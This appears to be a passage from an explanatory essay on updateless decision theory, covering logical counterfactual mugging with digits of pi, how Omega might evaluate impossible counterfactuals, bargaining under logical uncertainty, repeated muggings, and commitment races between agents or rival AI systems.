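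For a coin flip, the early agent can write out its whole policy in two lines, one for heads and one for tails, and its later selves can follow it blindly. Mathematics is harder because the later selves will be smarter. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) points out that the early agent cannot list everything it may one day prove and choose a response to each. It has to choose a complicated program to run later, which means handing control to something more powerful that the early agent does not understand. A person directing an AI more capable than they are has the same problem.

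On this picture, being updateless about mathematics is the same as choosing a successor. Suppose an agent must settle its policy within a thousand steps of computation. It treats anything it can't work out in that time as something it might observe later, and its policy assigns an act to each possible result. Such a policy is equivalent to a program that runs the harder computations, checks the results against the policy and outputs the act. Conversely, any program yields the policy "do whatever this program outputs".

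The agent is choosing which program to run once it has more resources. It is updateless about the harder computations because it chooses before it knows their results. The program is also the agent's successor, so it is Son-of-X, where X is the decision theory the agent used to choose it.

This strengthens Son-of-X's claim to be a serious theory. One objection is that nobody can say what Son-of-X would do without first working out what X would turn itself into. Another is that anyone with good reasons to like Son-of-X would have given it its own name. A supporter of X can answer that anyone who trusts X's decisions should trust its decision to replace itself.

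But as with a coin, the successor ignores any possibility outside the future of the modification. If the agent worked out the digit during its first thousand steps, it will choose a program that refuses to pay. An agent will take such possibilities into account only if its values cover them from the beginning.

### If the digit had been different

To decide whether to award the prize, Omega has to work out what the agent would do in a situation that mathematics rules out. Nesov illustrates this with the 10,001st digit, which is 5. Because the digit is odd, Omega will award the prize only if the agent would have paid $100 had the digit been even. Suppose the agent's program calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. If Omega runs the program unchanged, it will see the agent pay. Nesov's Omega instead replaces the calculation with the answer "even". The edited program does not pay, so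 the agent gets no prize.

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* objects that there is no objective answer to what the agent would do if the digit were even. Omega can find out what the agent would do if *told* that the digit was even by running its program with that message as input, though an agent that can check the digit will then discover that the message is false. But what the agent would do if the digit actually were even depends on how Omega edits the program, and an agent that knew Omega's method could rewrite itself so that the edited version paid. The commenter concludes that, whatever decision procedure an agent uses, some problem of this kind would give it a reason to replace that procedure.

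Nesov replies that the edit is easy enough to locate in this case. Everything the agent knows about the digit comes from one procedure, so Omega can change that procedure's output and leave the rest alone. Making 1 an even number would be far harder, because so much of the agent's other knowledge depends on 1 being odd.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) gives reasons to think that even a digit of pi is hard to isolate from the rest of mathematics. An advanced reasoner might estimate the digit by many methods at once, including encrypted calculations and ones that check themselves for tampering. To deceive such a reasoner consistently, Omega would have to falsify more and more mathematics. If Omega edits only the obvious calculations, the prize depends on where the agent keeps its other calculations.

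Suppose the true digit is one for which Omega pays, and two agents both know it. Omega's edits don't change the first agent's calculations. In Omega's imagined scenario, this agent still works out the true digit, concludes that the request for money can't be real, and sees almost no cost in agreeing to pay, so Omega gives it the prize. The edits do change the second agent's calculations, so in the imagined scenario it believes the false digit, refuses to pay, and gets nothing. The agents' payoffs differ because of how they calculate the digit, so the problem isn't fair in Yudkowsky's sense.

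In the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a participant suggests a more definite rule for Omega, which is to assume the false digit and look for the shortest proof of what the agent would do. A false assumption lets Omega prove both that the agent pays and that it refuses, but one proof will usually be shorter. The rule works best when calculating the digit is much harder than predicting the agent's behaviour. Another participant asks why an agent should lose the prize just because its digit is easy to calculate.

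*Doubts about Updatelessness* draws a practical lesson, which it explains with two random bits. Omega pays $2 if the second bit is 1, provided the agent would pay $1 if it is 0. The first bit matches the second 75% of the time, and the agent may look at it before choosing a policy. Without looking, a policy of paying is worth 50 cents on average. If the agent looks, and adopts a policy of paying only when the first bit is 1, it averages

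0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = 62.5 cents.

The agent should look at the first bit as long as Omega keeps that bit the same when it imagines the second one coming out differently. If Omega changes the first bit too, the agent does better to commit to a policy before looking. The agent should therefore use everything that Omega keeps the same in the imagined scenario, as with the practice tosses in Demski and colleagues' version of the mugging. For pi, that includes all the mathematics that Omega doesn't alter. The agent is then trying to influence a computation that Omega actually runs, and it doesn't have to care about mathematically impossible worlds.

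### Caring about the impossible

An agent that pays Omega after a coin toss might care about a world in which the coin fell the other way. That motive is harder to understand when the payment depends on a digit of pi instead. The 10,000th digit is even, and someone who believes that every possible world exists still doesn't believe in one where it is odd. According to Nesov, an agent that learns how a coin fell may find out only which possible world it is in, whereas it can learn from a calculation which worlds there are.

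Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) shows how strange the motive can look. An agent that wants only paperclips learns from Omega that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and verifies this for itself. Because the digit is odd, Omega has given this agent control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, a second agent, which wants only staples, would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples.

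The second agent now asks for control, arguing that they would both have agreed to swap before either knew the digit, since the swap gave the first agent an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of an even chance of 10¹⁰. Dai asks whether the first agent, if it should honour a bargain it would have made without knowing the millionth digit, should also honour one it would have made without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2. But if it should refuse now, it is unclear whether it should also have refused before it could calculate the digit, when the bargain looked excellent.

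Dai compares this to two people who are building an AI together and want different things from it. They could fix a compromise between their goals now, or have the AI work one out later, when it knows what each goal would require. If they fix it now, they will probably get the weights wrong, but if they wait, one of them may turn out to have nothing to bargain with.

The obvious cutoff is what the agent had already worked out when it could first commit. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), a report from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that a "stupid" agent, unable to calculate the digit, should agree to pay. Such an agent can't tell which of the two worlds is impossible, so it must give weight to both. But no agent would have committed on the chance that 1 + 1 is not 2, because it would have worked out the sum first. This is the informational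 cutoff again, and it doesn't help someone who thinks an agent should pay even if it has always known the digit.

A repeated version of the mugging makes paying look less reasonable. Omega asks for $100 after a coin lands tails, and the agent pays. A week later Omega returns with the same request about the same toss, and says it will keep coming back every week. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid on tails. The prior hasn't changed, so if paying once is right, an updateless agent should pay every week for as long as it can afford to. After 100 weeks it will have paid $10,000 because of a result it learned in the first week. Many people who would pay once will feel foolish by then, and more so if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

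One response is to let the agent learn slowly. It still chooses policies from a prior, but it gradually builds older information into that prior, so it pays for a while and eventually accepts that the coin landed tails. Another response is to treat the agent's two possible selves as parties to a bargain. Suppose each self starts with $500 and Omega will visit five times. An agent that maximises its average wealth agrees to pay every time, which leaves nothing on tails. Maximising the product of the two selves' final wealth is a standard way to model a fair bargain, and an agent that does this pays twice. It ends up with $300 on tails and $20,500 on heads, which gives a slightly higher product than paying three times.

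The repeated mugging will not persuade a committed defender of paying. It is equivalent to one offer with larger stakes, spread over many instalments, so the same reasoning applies to the hundredth payment as to the first. Omega will also foresee when the agent will stop paying, and would stop paying on heads at the same point. Still, the example does show the disadvantage of never being able to abandon a prior, which is greatest for an agent that fixed its prior before doing much thinking.

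### Too early and too late

Both cutoffs give an agent reason to commit early, but its policy may be worse if it has done less thinking. Participants in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* see no clear line between thinking too little and thinking too much before fixing a policy. An agent that thinks too long may calculate a fact it would have been better off ignoring.

The difficulty is that an agent faces a trade-off in using mathematical facts. Knowing the trillionth digit of pi might help it with other mathematics, but if it lets its acts depend on the digit, it can no longer coordinate with the self it would have been had the digit been different. It could have both benefits if it knew exactly where the digit would be useful. For example, if the only use was to answer a question on a quiz show, the agent could commit to calculating the digit for the show and ignoring it everywhere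 else. Usually, though, an agent doesn't know in advance which situations it will meet.

An updateless agent can know a fact without acting on it, so the hard part is deciding which facts its actions should depend on. It can't learn everything first and then decide what to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

A simple model makes the options clearer. Take all the facts an agent might learn, and say that it acts on a fact if some of its acts would have been different had the fact come out differently. A commitment is then a list of facts on which the agent will not act. With an empty list, it remains free to respond to everything. With a complete list, it behaves the same way whatever it finds out. (An updateless agent need not choose the complete list, since its prior may favour responding to most facts.)

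If there are only three facts, say a digit of pi, tomorrow's weather and a rival's plan, there are eight possible lists of facts for the agent to ignore. An agent that ignores only the digit responds to everything that an agent ignoring both the digit and the weather does, and to the weather as well. But an agent that ignores only the digit can't be ranked this way against one that ignores only the weather, because each uses a fact the other ignores. Agents therefore can't all be ranked on a single scale from less to more updateless.

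With infinitely many facts, there are more possible lists of facts than programs, so an agent can't adopt most of those lists. It needs a program that sorts facts as they come up. A crude program might reject anything that mentions a certain rival. A better one might run a copy of the agent's own reasoning on each fact, but the copy could react in the way the agent wanted to prevent. The agent also has to learn something about such a program before choosing it. It learns more with each further check, possibly including things it would have preferred not to act on. The model therefore describes the agent's choices, but not when the agent should stop thinking and make one.

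### Races to commit

The pressure to stop early is strongest when other agents face the same choice. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin use a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Alice's opponent can predict her perfectly and moves first. She loses 1 if she swerves, 10 if they crash, and nothing if only the opponent swerves. If she commits to driving straight whatever happens, an ordinary opponent will foresee this and swerve.

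But some opponents might drive straight regardless of what they predict. Driving straight then lowers Alice's expected payoff by 10 times the probability that she has met one of them, so she should commit to it only if that probability is below 1 in 10. If she commits before she thinks of such drivers, she will crash into every one she meets. Macé and colleagues therefore propose that an agent which becomes aware of a new possibility should switch to the policy it would have chosen at the start if it had thought of that possibility. They accept that opponents can sometimes exploit such an agent by bringing new possibilities to its attention.

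If both drivers can commit, each has a reason to do so before thinking about the other. A driver who makes even a rough guess at what the other will do may decide to swerve, and an opponent who expects this can exploit it. Each may therefore commit to driving straight while still knowing very little, and if both do, they crash.

A driver can discourage this without always driving straight. Suppose both drivers have Alice's payoffs and could agree to toss a coin for who swerves, losing 0.5 each on average. If Alice drives straight more than 5% of the time against anyone who refuses the coin toss and never swerves, that driver loses more than 0.5 on average and would have done better to accept. This works only on opponents who think about her response before they commit. It also assumes that both drivers consider the coin toss fair, and agents that fixed their priors early may have different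 ideas of fairness.

Two teams building rival AI systems could find themselves in a similar race. Each team has to decide how long its system should think before fixing its policy. If the system thinks too briefly, its estimates will be poor and it may choose a terrible policy, but if it thinks too long, it may work out what the other system has committed to and give way. Each team can gain by cutting its system's thinking shorter than would otherwise be best, so that its system commits first and the other has to adapt. If both teams do this, neither gets the advantage, and both systems are bound by policies they barely considered.

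A comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* suggests a way to postpone the choice. Someone unsure whether updateless reasoning is correct can resolve to become updateless with respect to her current prior if she later decides it is correct. She can then keep thinking without letting what she learns in the meantime count against the commitments she would make now. But the resolution has to bind her, or her later self may no longer see a reason to keep it. And a rival who inspects her reasoning today will see that she hasn't decided whether to commit, and may still try to commit first.
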